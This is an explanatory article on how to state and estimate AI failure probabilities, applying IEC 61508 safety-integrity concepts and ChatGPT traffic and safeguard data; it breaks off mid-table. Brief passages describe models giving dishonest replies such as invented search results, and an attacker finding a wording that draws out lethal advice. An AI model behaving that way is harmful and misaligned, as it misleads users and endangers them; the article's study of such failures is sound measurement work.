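# Measuring AI failure per query, per hour and per deployment

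## What a failure probability has to specify

Reliability engineers estimate how often machines and software fail. Their basic measure, the failure probability, is the chance that a system fails in a particular way over a particular amount of use, such as one request, one hour of running or the system's whole service life. Researchers now apply such measures to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

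A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next in a text. A chatbot writes its reply by randomly drawing one token at a time according to those probabilities, so the same question can get a good answer one time and a bad one the next. A query is one message that a user sends to get a reply.

Suppose that a chatbot recommends a lethal dose of a common medicine with a probability p of one in a billion per query. Both the failure and its probability are invented, but the table uses real traffic figures. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 700 million users sent ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, or about 26 messages per user.

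| Exposure | Queries | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One average user, one year | about 1,340 | 0.0000013 | about 1 in 750,000 |
| The operator, one day | about 2.6 billion | 2.6 | about 92% |
| The operator, one year | about 940 billion | 940 | so near 100% that the difference has no meaning |

Every row describes the same chatbot with the same p. A user could sensibly ignore a risk of 1 in 750,000, but the operator has to plan for two or three cases a day.

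### The reference traffic

From here on, "reference traffic" means those 18 billion messages a week, about 2.6 billion a day, with each message taken as one query. The figure is solid because Chatterji and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, had the company's own records. They also give an average of 2,627 million messages a day for the week ending 26 June 2025, or 18.4 billion for the week. This is a full count of messages on the consumer plans (Free, Plus and Pro).

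But it excludes business, enterprise and education accounts, as well as the traffic that other companies' software sends directly to OpenAI's models. OpenAI put that direct traffic at more than 15 billion tokens a minute when ChatGPT had just over 900 million weekly users. The number of users is also less reliable than the number of messages, because one person with two accounts, or a logged-out visitor with two devices, counts twice. The average per person is therefore probably a little above 26 messages a week.

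Usage has grown a lot since. The number of weekly users passed 900 million by February 2026, according to ПРАЙМ's *Число платных подписчиков ChatGPT превысило 100 миллионов* (2026), and one billion in August, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. OpenAI cited 1.2 billion in late September in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), and still gave "more than 1.2 billion" at a briefing in December.

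The total number of messages those people send is less clear. At the 2025 average, they would send about 31 billion a week. That average has probably changed. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they had at the start, but a large influx of new users would lower the average. The 2025 figure is dated, but it comes from an actual count of messages. Expected failures grow in proportion to traffic, so anyone who prefers 31 billion can multiply the operator's expected counts by 1.7.

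### The parts of a complete claim

A failure probability such as "one in a billion" is incomplete on its own. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) argues that a reliability figure applies to a particular group of users under particular conditions, and shows what a full claim might look like for an invented customer-support chatbot. The company would accept a given version only if, for a stated population of customers, the chance of a serious failure in one billing-dispute conversation were below 2.5%, with 95% confidence. The decision would hold for a stated period, and only while changes to the service stayed within stated limits.

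The failure needs a definition that two people would apply in the same way. In Zhao's example, "serious" covers materially wrong advice, disclosure of private account details and a false report that the dispute is settled, but not an awkward phrase. Refusals often make this difficult. Zhao describes work by Zhou and colleagues, who sorted answers from several families of language models into correct, incorrect and avoidant. The models that developers had adapted to follow instructions were more often correct, but they also dodged fewer questions and gave more plausible-sounding wrong answers. Whether such a model fails more or less often than its predecessor depends on whether a dodged question counts as a failure.

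A failure probability also has to specify the grader, which is the person, rule or model that applies the definition and decides whether an output counts as a failure (Zhao calls it the "oracle"). Graders make mistakes. People overlook errors, particularly on hard questions, and a language model acting as judge may favour longer answers or its own. Changing the grader can therefore change the measured failure rate even when the chatbot stays the same.

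The analyst must also specify the exposure unit, which is what failures are counted over. For a narrow service, a single query and its reply may be enough. A billing dispute can run to many messages, and then the analyst has to decide where a conversation begins and ends and how to score one that the customer abandons. The choice of unit can change the failure probability greatly. If one query in a thousand is about a dose of medicine, the invented chatbot's failure probability of one in a billion per query becomes one in a million per dosing question, with no change in its behaviour.

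Queries are also an awkward unit for an agent, a system that pursues a task through a series of actions, often with little human input between them. According to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), OpenAI's "dots" are always on and act without a prompt, watching a user's email and calendar for changes and browsing websites on a cloud computer. Hours of running and whole tasks are more natural units for such an agent, though an agent can do damage during a task and still end with the right answer.

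Conditions of use matter because p is an average over the questions people ask. Engineers call the distribution of demands and conditions that a system meets in use its operational profile. A nurse who puts ten dosing questions a day to the invented chatbot faces a yearly risk of about 1 in 275, compared with 1 in 750,000 for the average user. A real model's failure rate also depends on what it is asked. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. If nine in ten of a user's questions resembled the first test and the rest resembled the second, about 13% of the answers would be wrong. If the proportions were reversed, about 41% would be wrong. Zhao also cites Sclar and colleagues, who found that changing the format of prompts without changing their meaning moved LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by as much as 76 percentage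 points.

The last things to specify are the period and the version of the system in use. A deployment is one release of a system, from its launch until the operator withdraws or replaces it. A release includes the model, its standing instructions, the documents the system can look up, the filters and the routing of queries between models. All of these affect how often the system fails, so an operator who changes any of them may have to measure again.

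In Zhao's example, the 95% describes the strength of the evidence that the chatbot's failure probability is below the 2.5% limit. Zhao imagines a test that gives a best estimate of 1.8% and an upper confidence bound of 2.9%. Because the upper bound exceeds 2.5%, the company should not accept the chatbot on that evidence, even though its true failure probability may well be below the limit.

### Independent trials and constant rates

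Two simple models cover most of the arithmetic. In the model of independent trials, each query fails with the same probability p, regardless of what happens on the others. The chance of no failure in n queries is then (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.1 and three queries, that is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so the chance of at least one failure is 27.1%. Adding the three probabilities would give 30%, which is too high because the sum counts runs with multiple failures more than once.

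In the other model, a system runs continuously rather than in separate trials, and fails at a constant rate λ, say 0.1 failures an hour. Its hazard rate is the chance that it fails in the next short interval, given no failure so far, divided by the length of that interval. Because λ is constant, the hazard rate is the same in the first hour as in the thousandth. The chance of no failure by time t is e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. After three hours that is e^(−0.3), or 0.741, which leaves a 25.9% chance of at least one failure.

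The exponential formula follows from the formula for trials. We can divide the time t into n equal slices, each short enough that the probability of a failure within it is about λt/n. If we treat the slices as independent trials, the probability of no failure in any of them is (1 − λt/n)^n, which approaches e^(−λt) as n increases.

The same thing happens with queries when p is small. If the expected number of failures stays at one while the trials become more numerous and less risky, the chance of no failure approaches the 36.8% given by the exponential. It is 25% for two trials at p = 0.5, 34.9% for ten at 0.1, and 36.6% for a hundred at 0.01. The mismatch depends on np²/2, which is less than one in a million for a p of one in a billion over a year of reference traffic, so either formula works at that scale.

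An operator can turn a per-query probability into a rate by multiplying it by the traffic. Reference traffic averages about 107 million queries an hour, so a probability of one failure per billion queries gives 0.107 failures an hour, or about one every nine hours. Real traffic is higher by day than at night, and the failure rate varies with it. The calculation still works if the expected number of failures over the whole period replaces λt in the exponent.

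A system's failure rate is the sum of the rates from separate faults, and these rates vary so much that a count of known bugs is a poor guide to reliability. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2.

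Probability, rate and expected count are different quantities, though people often use the terms interchangeably. A probability lies between 0 and 1 and has no unit of time. A rate is measured per unit of time, so its numerical value changes with the unit: 0.107 failures an hour is the same rate as 2.6 a day. An expected count is an average number of failures, np for trials or λt for time, and can exceed one. When it is small, it nearly equals the chance of at least one failure (an expected count of 0.01 gives a chance of 0.995%). The difference grows as the expected count rises. An expected count of 1 gives a 63% chance of at least one failure, and the operator's 2.6 failures a day give a 92% chance of at least one in a day.

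The expected count needs only the average p, but the chance of at least one failure also depends on whether failures cluster. In the earlier example of three queries at p = 0.1, suppose that a single fault makes them either all fail or all succeed. The expected count is still 0.3, but the chance of at least one failure drops from 27.1% to 10%. Clustering is quite likely for language models, because queries in one conversation build on each other, and separate users may depend on the same stored documents or servers. Zhao warns that 2,000 responses linked in this way can hold far less information than 2,000 independent trials.

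The trial model suits a chatbot that waits for a query, and the rate model suits an agent that runs all day. Similarly, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment, sets separate targets for equipment that acts on demand and equipment in continuous use.

### Reliability, safety and security

Readers can also misjudge what kind of assurance a low failure probability offers. Reliability means doing what the service requires under stated conditions. Safety means avoiding intolerable harm, and security means withstanding threats, including deliberate attacks. The invented chatbot could eliminate its lethal-dose failures by refusing every question about medicine, which would make it safer in this respect but useless to the nurse. A chatbot that constantly misspells drug names is also unreliable, but it may never hurt anyone.

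The calculation is least reliable for security, because p is based on queries as they arrive in ordinary use, and an attacker does not choose queries at random. If somebody finds a wording that brings out the lethal advice half the time, a thousand such messages will produce about 500 failures, compared with 2.6 a day from everyone else. The earlier estimate of one in a billion may still have been accurate for the traffic it was based on. Zhao therefore treats a low average failure probability as one piece of evidence about safety and security, and asks for a separate analysis of possible harms for safety, and of likely attackers and their targets for security.

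## Failure on demand and failure per hour in safety standards

Chemical plants, railways and factories rely on equipment whose job is to prevent accidents, such as a valve that shuts a gas line when the pressure climbs too high. Engineers call that job a safety function. IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers safety functions that depend on electrical, electronic or programmable parts. It sets separate targets for equipment that acts on demand and equipment in continuous use. The current edition was published in 2010, and several industries have their own standards derived from IEC 61508.

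The reasons for the separate targets carry over to chatbots and agents, although part of the arithmetic does not.

### How often a safety function has to act

The choice of target depends on how often something calls on the function. The testing company Intertek, in *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026), lists the standard's three modes. In low-demand and high-demand modes, the function acts only on demand. Demands come no more than once a year in low-demand mode and more often in high-demand mode. In continuous mode, the function keeps the equipment safe as part of normal operation.

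An emergency shutdown valve on a gas line usually works in low-demand mode. A separate control system normally keeps the pressure steady, and the valve has to close only if that system fails or something happens that it cannot handle, such as a fire. The valve's pressure sensor may run all year, but the mode depends on how often the valve has to close. Similarly, a home smoke alarm monitors the air constantly, but most households go years without a fire.

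If the valve seizes, gas still flows through it and nobody notices. In *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, a set of teaching slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, Lundteigen and Rausand classify this as a dangerous undetected failure. It harms nobody until the pressure surges. Technicians can find the fault earlier with a proof test, in which they operate the valve at regular intervals to check that it still works. The risk therefore depends on both how often faults occur and how long they stay hidden.

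A railway signal works in continuous mode, because every train depends on it. If it shows green when the track ahead is occupied, the next train may be only minutes away, so a yearly test would come too late. Almost any dangerous failure can lead directly to an accident, so the railway needs to know how often the signal fails. Much factory machinery is similar. A press that has to stop whenever an operator opens its guard may get dozens of demands in a shift, so a broken interlock will soon become apparent.

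Many devices also run automatic checks on themselves. For the valve, a fault that these checks find and technicians quickly repair adds very little risk. For the signal, detection helps only if the system then puts itself into a safe state, normally red, before the next train arrives. But shutting down signalling can also create risk. Lundteigen and Rausand describe how, after a needless shutdown, staff direct trains by hand and may send two into the same section of track.

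### The SIL table

For low-demand functions, the standard uses PFDavg, the average probability that the function cannot act when a demand occurs. For high-demand and continuous functions, it uses PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. PFH is a rate, but its older name, "probability of dangerous failure per hour", still causes confusion.

Each measure has four bands, called safety integrity levels (SILs), and SIL 4 is the strictest. The second and third columns below give the bands as Intertek reproduces them. The last column converts the low-demand band into failures per hour for a function that gets one demand a year.

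| SIL | PFDavg (low demand) | PFH (high demand or continuous) | PFDavg band at one demand a year, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10^-5 to 10^-4 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 | 1.1 × 10^-9 to 1.1 × 10^-8 |
| 3 | 10^-4 to 10^-3 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 | 1.1 × 10^-8 to 1.1 × 10^-7 |
| 2 | 10^-3 to 10^-2 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 | 1.1 × 10^-7 to 1.1 × 10^-6 |
| 1 | 10^-2 to 10^-1 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 | 1.1 × 10^-6 to 1.1 × 10^-5 |

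The PFDavg and PFH limits differ by a factor of 10,000 because a year has 8,760 hours and the boundary between the two modes is one demand a year. A function that fails on one demand in 100 and gets one demand a year will fail 0.01 times a year. Dividing by 8,760 gives 1.1 × 10^-6 failures an hour, close to the upper limit of SIL 2 in the PFH column. A given SIL therefore allows roughly the same frequency of accidents in both modes at the boundary. With fewer demands, the same PFDavg means fewer accidents. At one demand every ten years, for example, a function that fails one time in 100 allows one accident in 1,000 years.

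The table stops at 10^-5 per demand and 10^-9 per hour, and engineers may not set a lower target for a single safety system. Aviation regulators also use 10^-9 per flight hour for catastrophic failures. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the next edition, describes these limits as the best that relatively complex systems, such as programmable ones, can achieve at present. The invented chatbot's failure probability of one in a billion per query is far below the per-demand limit. Its failure probability per dosing question is one in a million, which is still ten times lower than the standard would let an engineer claim for one programmable system.

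To earn a SIL, a device must meet its failure target and also the standard's requirements for how a team specifies, designs, tests, documents and maintains the function, and for how independent its assessors must be. The standard also restricts the architecture, for example by requiring backup channels. Here engineers use figures such as the safe failure fraction, the share of all failures that are either harmless in themselves or caught by the device's own checks. Suppose that in a million hours a device has five safe failures, three dangerous ones that it detects and two that it misses. Its safe failure fraction is 80%. If a redesign triples the safe failures to 15, the fraction rises to 90%, although the device is just as likely as before to be stuck when someone needs it. Lundteigen and Rausand note that engineers have disputed whether the measure is suitable.

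### From a failure rate to PFDavg

The simplest case is a single valve with no backup. It has dangerous undetected failures at a constant rate λ, and technicians test it every τ hours. Assuming each test finds any fault and repair is immediate, the valve starts every interval in working order.

The chance that the valve has failed by time t after a test is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt when λt is small. It rises in an almost straight line from zero just after one test to λτ just before the next. PFDavg is the average height of that line:

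PFDavg = (1/τ) ∫₀^τ PFD(t) dt ≈ (1/τ) ∫₀^τ λt dt = λτ/2

In this result, λτ is the probability that the valve fails during the interval. On average the fault appears halfway through, so it is present for half the interval.

A device with λ = 2 × 10^-6 per hour has one dangerous failure in about 57 years. If it is tested yearly, its average probability of failure on demand, λτ/2, is 2 × 10^-6 × 8,760 / 2, or about 0.0088 (the exact exponential gives 0.0087), which is in the SIL 2 band. If the same device serves a function in frequent use, the relevant number is its PFH of 2 × 10^-6, which is in the SIL 1 band.

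Both figures are correct. PFDavg accounts for the yearly test, which will often remove a hidden fault before a demand occurs. PFH does not, because in frequent use a demand usually occurs before technicians find the fault.

The test schedule therefore has a large effect on PFDavg, while the valve's PFH stays at 2 × 10^-6. With a test every two years, the same valve has a PFDavg of 0.0175 and drops to the SIL 1 band. With a monthly test, its PFDavg is 0.00073, which is in the SIL 3 band.

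More testing does not always help. Suppose each test disables the valve for two hours while the plant keeps running. Twelve tests a year then add 24 hours of downtime, or 0.0027 of the year, and the total rises to about 0.0035, back in the SIL 2 band. The best test interval under these assumptions is about two months, which still gives a total of 0.0028. No test schedule would get this valve to SIL 3 unless something else protected the plant during the tests.

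### From PFDavg to accidents

A plant's managers care about how often accidents happen, which depends on the demands as well as on the valve. Lundteigen and Rausand call this the hazardous event frequency, and for a low-demand function they calculate it as

hazardous event frequency = demand rate × PFDavg

If the pressure surges once every five years and the valve has a PFDavg of 0.0088, the accident frequency is 0.2 × 0.0088 = 0.00176 per year, or about one accident every 570 years.

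Engineers can also work backwards from a tolerable accident rate to the PFDavg the valve needs. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, which reproduces IEC guidance, divides the tolerable accident rate by the demand rate. If one accident in 2,000 years is tolerable and a surge occurs every five years, the valve needs a PFDavg of 0.0005 / 0.2, or 0.0025. Both this figure and the 0.0088 of the valve with a yearly test are in the SIL 2 band, but 0.0088 is more than three times the required value, so the band is too coarse to replace the calculation. Testing the valve every three months would lower its PFDavg to 0.0022.

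The multiplication also assumes that whatever causes the demand does not disable the valve. According to the IEC guidance, the calculation holds only if the safety system is adequately independent of the equipment it protects. Suppose the control system and the valve share a pressure sensor, and a false low reading causes one surge in 50. The control system then lets the pressure rise and the valve never receives the signal to close, a common-cause failure that improving the valve will not prevent. Those surges alone cause an accident every 250 years. Adding the ordinary failures brings the rate to about one accident every 175 years, compared with one every 570 in the original calculation.

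Some demands also last for a period of time. A fire pump has to start and then keep running until the fire is out, so Lundteigen and Rausand suggest two measures for it: PFDavg, and the probability that the pump survives a specified running time. If the pump fails to start on 1% of demands, and once running fails at a rate of 0.001 an hour, the chance that it fails to start or stops during a four-hour fire is about 1.4%. An agent that has to start a task correctly and then work on it for hours needs a similar pair of measures.

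### The boundary at one demand a year

Lundteigen and Rausand ask their students why the boundary between the modes is at one demand a year, and why the measure should change there at all. They add that other work has shown PFDavg to be usable in part of the high-demand range. They don't answer either question in the slides, but the valve with a yearly test helps show what happens as demands become more frequent.

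| Demands a year | Demand rate × PFDavg, per year | Accidents a year if the first failed demand leads to repair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00088 | 0.00085 |
| 1 | 0.0088 | 0.0064 |
| 12 | 0.105 | 0.016 |
| 365 | 3.2 | 0.0175 |

The multiplication gives far too high an accident rate in the lower rows. A valve that seizes 0.0175 times a year cannot cause 3.2 accidents a year if somebody repairs it after the first one. The simple formula counts an accident for every demand that arrives while the valve is stuck, but in practice the first such demand exposes the fault. Lundteigen and Rausand therefore give PFH as an upper limit on the hazardous event frequency for a high-demand function.

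The last column assumes that demands arrive at random at an average rate d. The share of faults that meet a demand before the next test is then 1 − (1 − e^(−dτ))/(dτ). The simple formula is 3% too high at one demand in ten years and 36% too high at one a year, and it gives more than six times the correct value at one a month. The error grows smoothly, with no jump at one demand a year. It depends only on dτ, the average number of demands per test interval, so it is the same for a valve with monthly demands and monthly tests as for one with yearly demands and yearly tests, yet IEC 61508 puts the two valves in different modes.

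The fixed boundary is easy to apply, but it can change a device's rating abruptly. If demands rise from 0.9 to 1.1 a year, this valve drops from the SIL 2 band to the SIL 1 band, although the risk has barely changed. A manufacturer might assume that demands will be rare in order to use the easier low-demand mode, but Intertek notes that machinery standards such as ISO 13849 can require high-demand or continuous mode.

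### What PFDavg leaves out for software

So far, λ has been the failure rate of a part that seizes or corrodes. Software does not wear out, and Ladkin argues in *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* that its errors on demand add nothing to PFDavg.

PFDavg is mean unavailability, the average over time of the probability that the function is out of action. It does not measure actual downtime, so a valve that happened to work all year still had a PFDavg of 0.0088. A program that acts on demand has another kind of failure probability, the chance that it responds wrongly to the next demand even though it was ready to run. Ladkin calls this the Bernoulli-pfd. It is the p of the independent-trials model and stays constant throughout the product's life.

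Suppose a shutdown program mishandles certain pressure readings. Before a surge, the program is idle and ready, so the safety function is available. When the surge arrives, the program runs and gives the wrong answer. The function was never out of action before the demand, so the failure does not count as unavailability.

Ladkin turns this into a proof. A function can fail at time t because it is unavailable, or because it is available and a demand then triggers a software error. He averages the probability of each over the interval between tests. Unavailability lasts for some time, so it adds to the average. Demands happen at a finite number of separate instants, which together take up no time, so the software errors contribute exactly zero.

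The proof oddly implies that a program that gave the wrong answer to every demand would also contribute zero, because Ladkin includes only actual demands in the average. But Lundteigen and Rausand define PFDavg as the average probability that the function cannot act *if* a demand occurs. This could be read as the probability of failure if a demand arrived at a given moment, averaged over all moments. The average would then include the software's failure probability p and equal U + (1 − U)p, where U is the unavailability.

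Ladkin's practical point holds either way, because λτ/2 has no term for software errors and an engineer has to add one. With U = 0.0088 and p = 0.002, a demand fails with probability 0.0107. The hardware calculation alone would put the function in SIL 2, but this probability is too high for that band.

Software can also be unavailable, because it hangs or because it is still running or resetting after the previous demand. Ladkin mentions the Mars Pathfinder probe, whose software suffered a priority inversion, a fault in which a less important task holds up a more important one. Software is certain to fail on demand while it is unavailable, so Ladkin describes it as two processes, one with failure probability p when it is ready and one with failure probability 1 when it is not.

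If each run takes two seconds and each reset takes eight, 100 demands a year make the program unavailable for 1,000 seconds, or about 0.003% of the year. That figure is reassuring only if demands are spread out, because a second demand that arrives five seconds after the first is certain to fail.

A chatbot's per-query failure probability p is like the Bernoulli-pfd. Testing the valve twice as often halves its PFDavg, because operators repair any fault a test reveals. Repeating a test on an unchanged chatbot improves the estimate of p but does not lower p.

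As demands become more frequent, accidents from the valve level off at 0.0175 a year because one repair ends a whole run of failures. A program that fails independently on one demand in 1,000 has no such ceiling, so 1,000 demands a year give one expected failure and a million give 1,000. Multiplying the invented chatbot's p by reference traffic therefore gives a valid rate of 0.107 failures an hour, even though the same method doesn't work for the valve at one demand a month. If the operator corrects the error after the first report, the chatbot's failures may level off too, but the corrected chatbot is a new version with its own p.

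Ladkin's trials must also be independent, and each must begin with the program in an acceptable starting state. The first message of a new conversation roughly meets that condition, but later messages do not because they build on earlier ones.

### Whether software can have a failure probability

Some engineers object that a Bernoulli-pfd, such as "one failure in 1,000 demands", has no meaning because it does not describe anything about the program. Hardware fails at random, but software failures are systematic, meaning that they come from mistakes in the specification, design or code. An ordinary program given the same input and internal state fails either every time or never.

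According to IEC's 2025 draft, the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", but the committee allows engineers to treat the numerical target as achieved if they have met all the standard's requirements. A SIL 3 rating for software therefore means that a team has followed the practices required for SIL 3, not that anyone has measured fewer than one failure in 1,000 demands. The committee bases these practices on industrial experience and judgement, and their link to the numerical target is a convention.

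Zhao's reply is that the failures are still uncertain to an assessor, for two reasons. The assessor does not know which inputs trigger a failure (if she did, the developers could fix the fault), and she does not know which inputs will arrive in future. For a fixed program, Zhao adds up the probabilities of all the demands on which it fails, taken from the operational profile:

p = Σ O(x) P(x)

Here P(x) is the probability that the next demand is x, and O(x) is 1 if the program fails dangerously on x and 0 otherwise.

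Suppose that one pressure surge in 500 also knocks out a sensor, and that the shutdown program fails on exactly those surges. Whether it fails on a particular surge is fixed in advance, but the chance that it fails on the next one is 0.002. At another plant with older sensors, the combination may occur in one surge in 50, which would give the same program a failure probability of 0.02. The probability depends on both the program and how it is used, so a supplier cannot state it for the program alone.

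I think this is a good answer to the claim that the probability does not exist, but it does not show that anyone can measure that probability. The IEC draft is about measurement, where its caution is reasonable. A plant may have recorded only a handful of real surges, too few to estimate P(x) well, and the number of test demands needed grows rapidly as the target failure probability gets smaller.

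The objection is even weaker for a chatbot that draws its tokens at random, because O(x) is then a probability between 0 and 1 rather than exactly 0 or 1. Even someone who knew every future query could not predict which replies would be wrong. An operator can remove most of this randomness by making the model always choose the most probable token. The chatbot then behaves much more like an ordinary program, and Zhao's reply applies to it in the same way.

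### What the standards say about machine learning

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 predates today's language models, and IEC had not published its replacement by mid-November 2026. The final vote on Part 1 closed on 13 November, according to the catalogue entry for IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026). The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists the third edition as expected in early 2027.

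The new edition deals with AI mainly by sorting it into classes and referring engineers to other documents. The classes come from ISO/IEC technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024). Broadly, class I is technology that existing safety standards can handle, class II needs additional methods, and class III is technology for which suitable methods are not yet available. Under the 2025 draft, Part 1 applies to class I on its own, and to class II only together with another document, TS 22440. For class III, the draft extends SILs only to the hardware that runs the software, so a server could have a SIL while the model running on it had none.

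TR 5469 gives no failure probability for machine learning, but it explains why one is hard to justify. The text, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), starts from the difficulty of explaining why a learned function behaves as it does and guaranteeing its performance. Engineers can compare a model with the science behind its function only if they understand that science, and machine learning is most useful where no such understanding exists.

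A model will also be wrong about any important case that its training data leave out. Adding more examples of common cases can make the model worse at handling rare but real ones, which are largely what safety functions are for. A model that keeps learning in use also drifts from the version that the engineers tested. The verification problems listed in the report include the lack of a specification written in advance, the limits of test coverage and the difficulty of separating one behaviour of the system from another. All three apply to a general-purpose chatbot, so I don't expect it to qualify as class I.

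TS 22440 is meant to turn this guidance into requirements. Part 1 is intended for use alongside the existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards body DIN. In a notice, the British body BSI promises specific details on machine learning. Part 3, which contains worked examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's entry, *Artificial intelligence*. Until the series is complete, engineers have little settled guidance on putting a learned model inside a safety function.

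Both documents also cover a more conservative design, in which a conventional safety function guards a system that uses AI. For example, the operator of the invented chatbot could add a checker, a simple program that compares every dose in a reply with a table of safe limits and blocks the reply if any dose exceeds its limit. A demand on the checker occurs whenever the chatbot is about to recommend a lethal dose. If that happens once in a billion queries, the checker faces about 940 demands a year at reference traffic, so it works in high-demand mode.

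If the checker misses one lethal dose in 1,000, about one a year gets through. That miss rate would put a low-demand function in the SIL 2 band. In high-demand mode, one failure a year is about 10^-4 an hour, which is about ten times the limit for SIL 1, the least strict level. To reach SIL 1, the checker would have to miss fewer than one lethal dose in about 10,700.

This also assumes that the checker and the chatbot make mistakes independently. If 5% of the lethal doses came from a wrong entry in a drug table that both used, the checker would miss all 47 of those doses each year.

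## Failure probability per query

A pressure surge is easy to recognise as a demand on a shutdown valve. For a chatbot, the analyst has to decide whether a demand is one message, a whole conversation or a task such as settling a billing dispute. What counts as a demand also depends on the function being assessed. Every query is a demand if the function is answering questions, but only a few are if it is a safeguard such as steering a suicidal user towards help.

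### Messages, conversations and tasks

Zhao compares language-model services with four simpler estimation problems on ten points, four of which are in this table.

| System | One trial | Failure | How anyone finds out | What can link trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | One toss | Tails when heads is required | By looking | Very little, if the coin and the toss stay the same |
| Safety software | One demand on the safety function | The function does not act as specified | Specification, plant records, test results | A state left over from the previous demand |
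| Image classifier | One image | A wrong label | A reference label, which may itself be wrong | Duplicates, or many images from one source |
| Autonomous vehicle | A trip or scenario, or a mile or hour of driving | A crash, near miss or unsafe manoeuvre | Sensor records and expert review | Shared roads, weather and traffic |
| Language-model service | A reply, a conversation or a task | Invented facts, an unsafe reply, a privacy leak, an unresolved task | Rules, people or another model | Earlier messages, shared users, stored documents, memory |

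Most of the difficulties in the bottom row already affect simpler systems. For example, image labels can be wrong, and neighbouring miles of driving share weather. A chatbot has these difficulties all at once, which makes its reliability harder to model, although Zhao argues that reliability still means the same thing.

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) counts tasks instead of single queries. A task may take several prompts, but tasks can be treated as independent trials if the user opens a new chat for each one and the model carries no memory between chats.

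Converting a failure rate per message into a rate per task requires knowing whether errors are independent and how often users correct them. Suppose that a billing dispute takes six messages and that 1% of the chatbot's replies contain a serious error. If the errors are independent and any one of them ruins the task, 5.9% of disputes fail. If customers notice half of these errors and get the chatbot to correct them, about 3% fail. But if all the errors occur in conversations where the chatbot misreads the account at the start and gets all six replies wrong, only 1% fail.

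### When a safeguard is the function

A safeguard's failure rate over all messages is the share of messages that need it multiplied by the probability that it fails on such a message. The same multiplication gave the shutdown valve's hazardous event frequency.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At reference traffic, that is 9 million messages and just over a million users a week.

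These demand rates describe what users write, and would be just as high if ChatGPT answered all those messages perfectly. They are also defined differently (the figure for messages includes implicit signs), so dividing 9 million by a million does not give the number of messages per person at risk.

Even the demand rate is uncertain, because signs of suicidal intent are rare and detectors make mistakes. If 0.05% of messages contain such signs, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the other messages will flag 0.095% of all messages, and fewer than half of those will be genuine. OpenAI accepts some false positives in order to miss fewer real cases, and warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

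The other number in the product is the probability of failure on demand. If the safeguard failed on one such message in 1,000 (an invented figure), there would be about 9,000 bad replies a week, or one in every two million messages.

OpenAI's test results cannot replace the invented figure. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, automated graders found that the updated GPT-5 complied with the desired behaviour 91% of the time. Multiplying the remaining 9% by 9 million messages gives 810,000 failures a week, but this is not a valid estimate because OpenAI chose those conversations for being likely to draw bad replies. It says the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". The graders also apply several safety conditions at once, so the 9% may include replies that fell short without being dangerous. Even clinicians agreed with each other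 on only 71% to 77% of their ratings of such replies.

The hard tests are also an unreliable guide to relative improvement. The table compares the August 2025 version of GPT-5 with the October update. The last column is OpenAI's estimate of how much bad replies declined in real traffic.

| Area | Bad replies on hard tests | Decline on hard tests | Estimated decline in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
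| Psychosis and mania | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50% to 3% | 94% | about 80% |

For suicide and self-harm, the two declines nearly match, although the estimate for real traffic also includes the effect of other safeguards OpenAI introduced. In the other two areas, the improvement was larger in the tests than in real use.

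### Replaying real conversations

To learn how often a model fails in use, an analyst needs graded replies to ordinary messages. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested a way to get them before release. The OpenAI team picked user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations and had the new model reply to each one, given the conversation up to that point. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The team used the share of replies that showed each misbehaviour as the forecast of its rate after release. Once the model was in use, the team graded its real replies the same way and compared the two rates.

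Eleven of the behaviours involve harmful content or emotional harm, such as harassment or unsafe help with self-harm. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a web search. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of OpenAI's "Thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. It left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models, so its rates may not hold for ChatGPT as a whole.

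The main trial was a set of registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The team filed its first set on 6 March 2026, before the model's release, then improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on 20 April. The model had been in use for weeks by then, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. The table shows seven of the 20 behaviours, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate | Previous model's rate |
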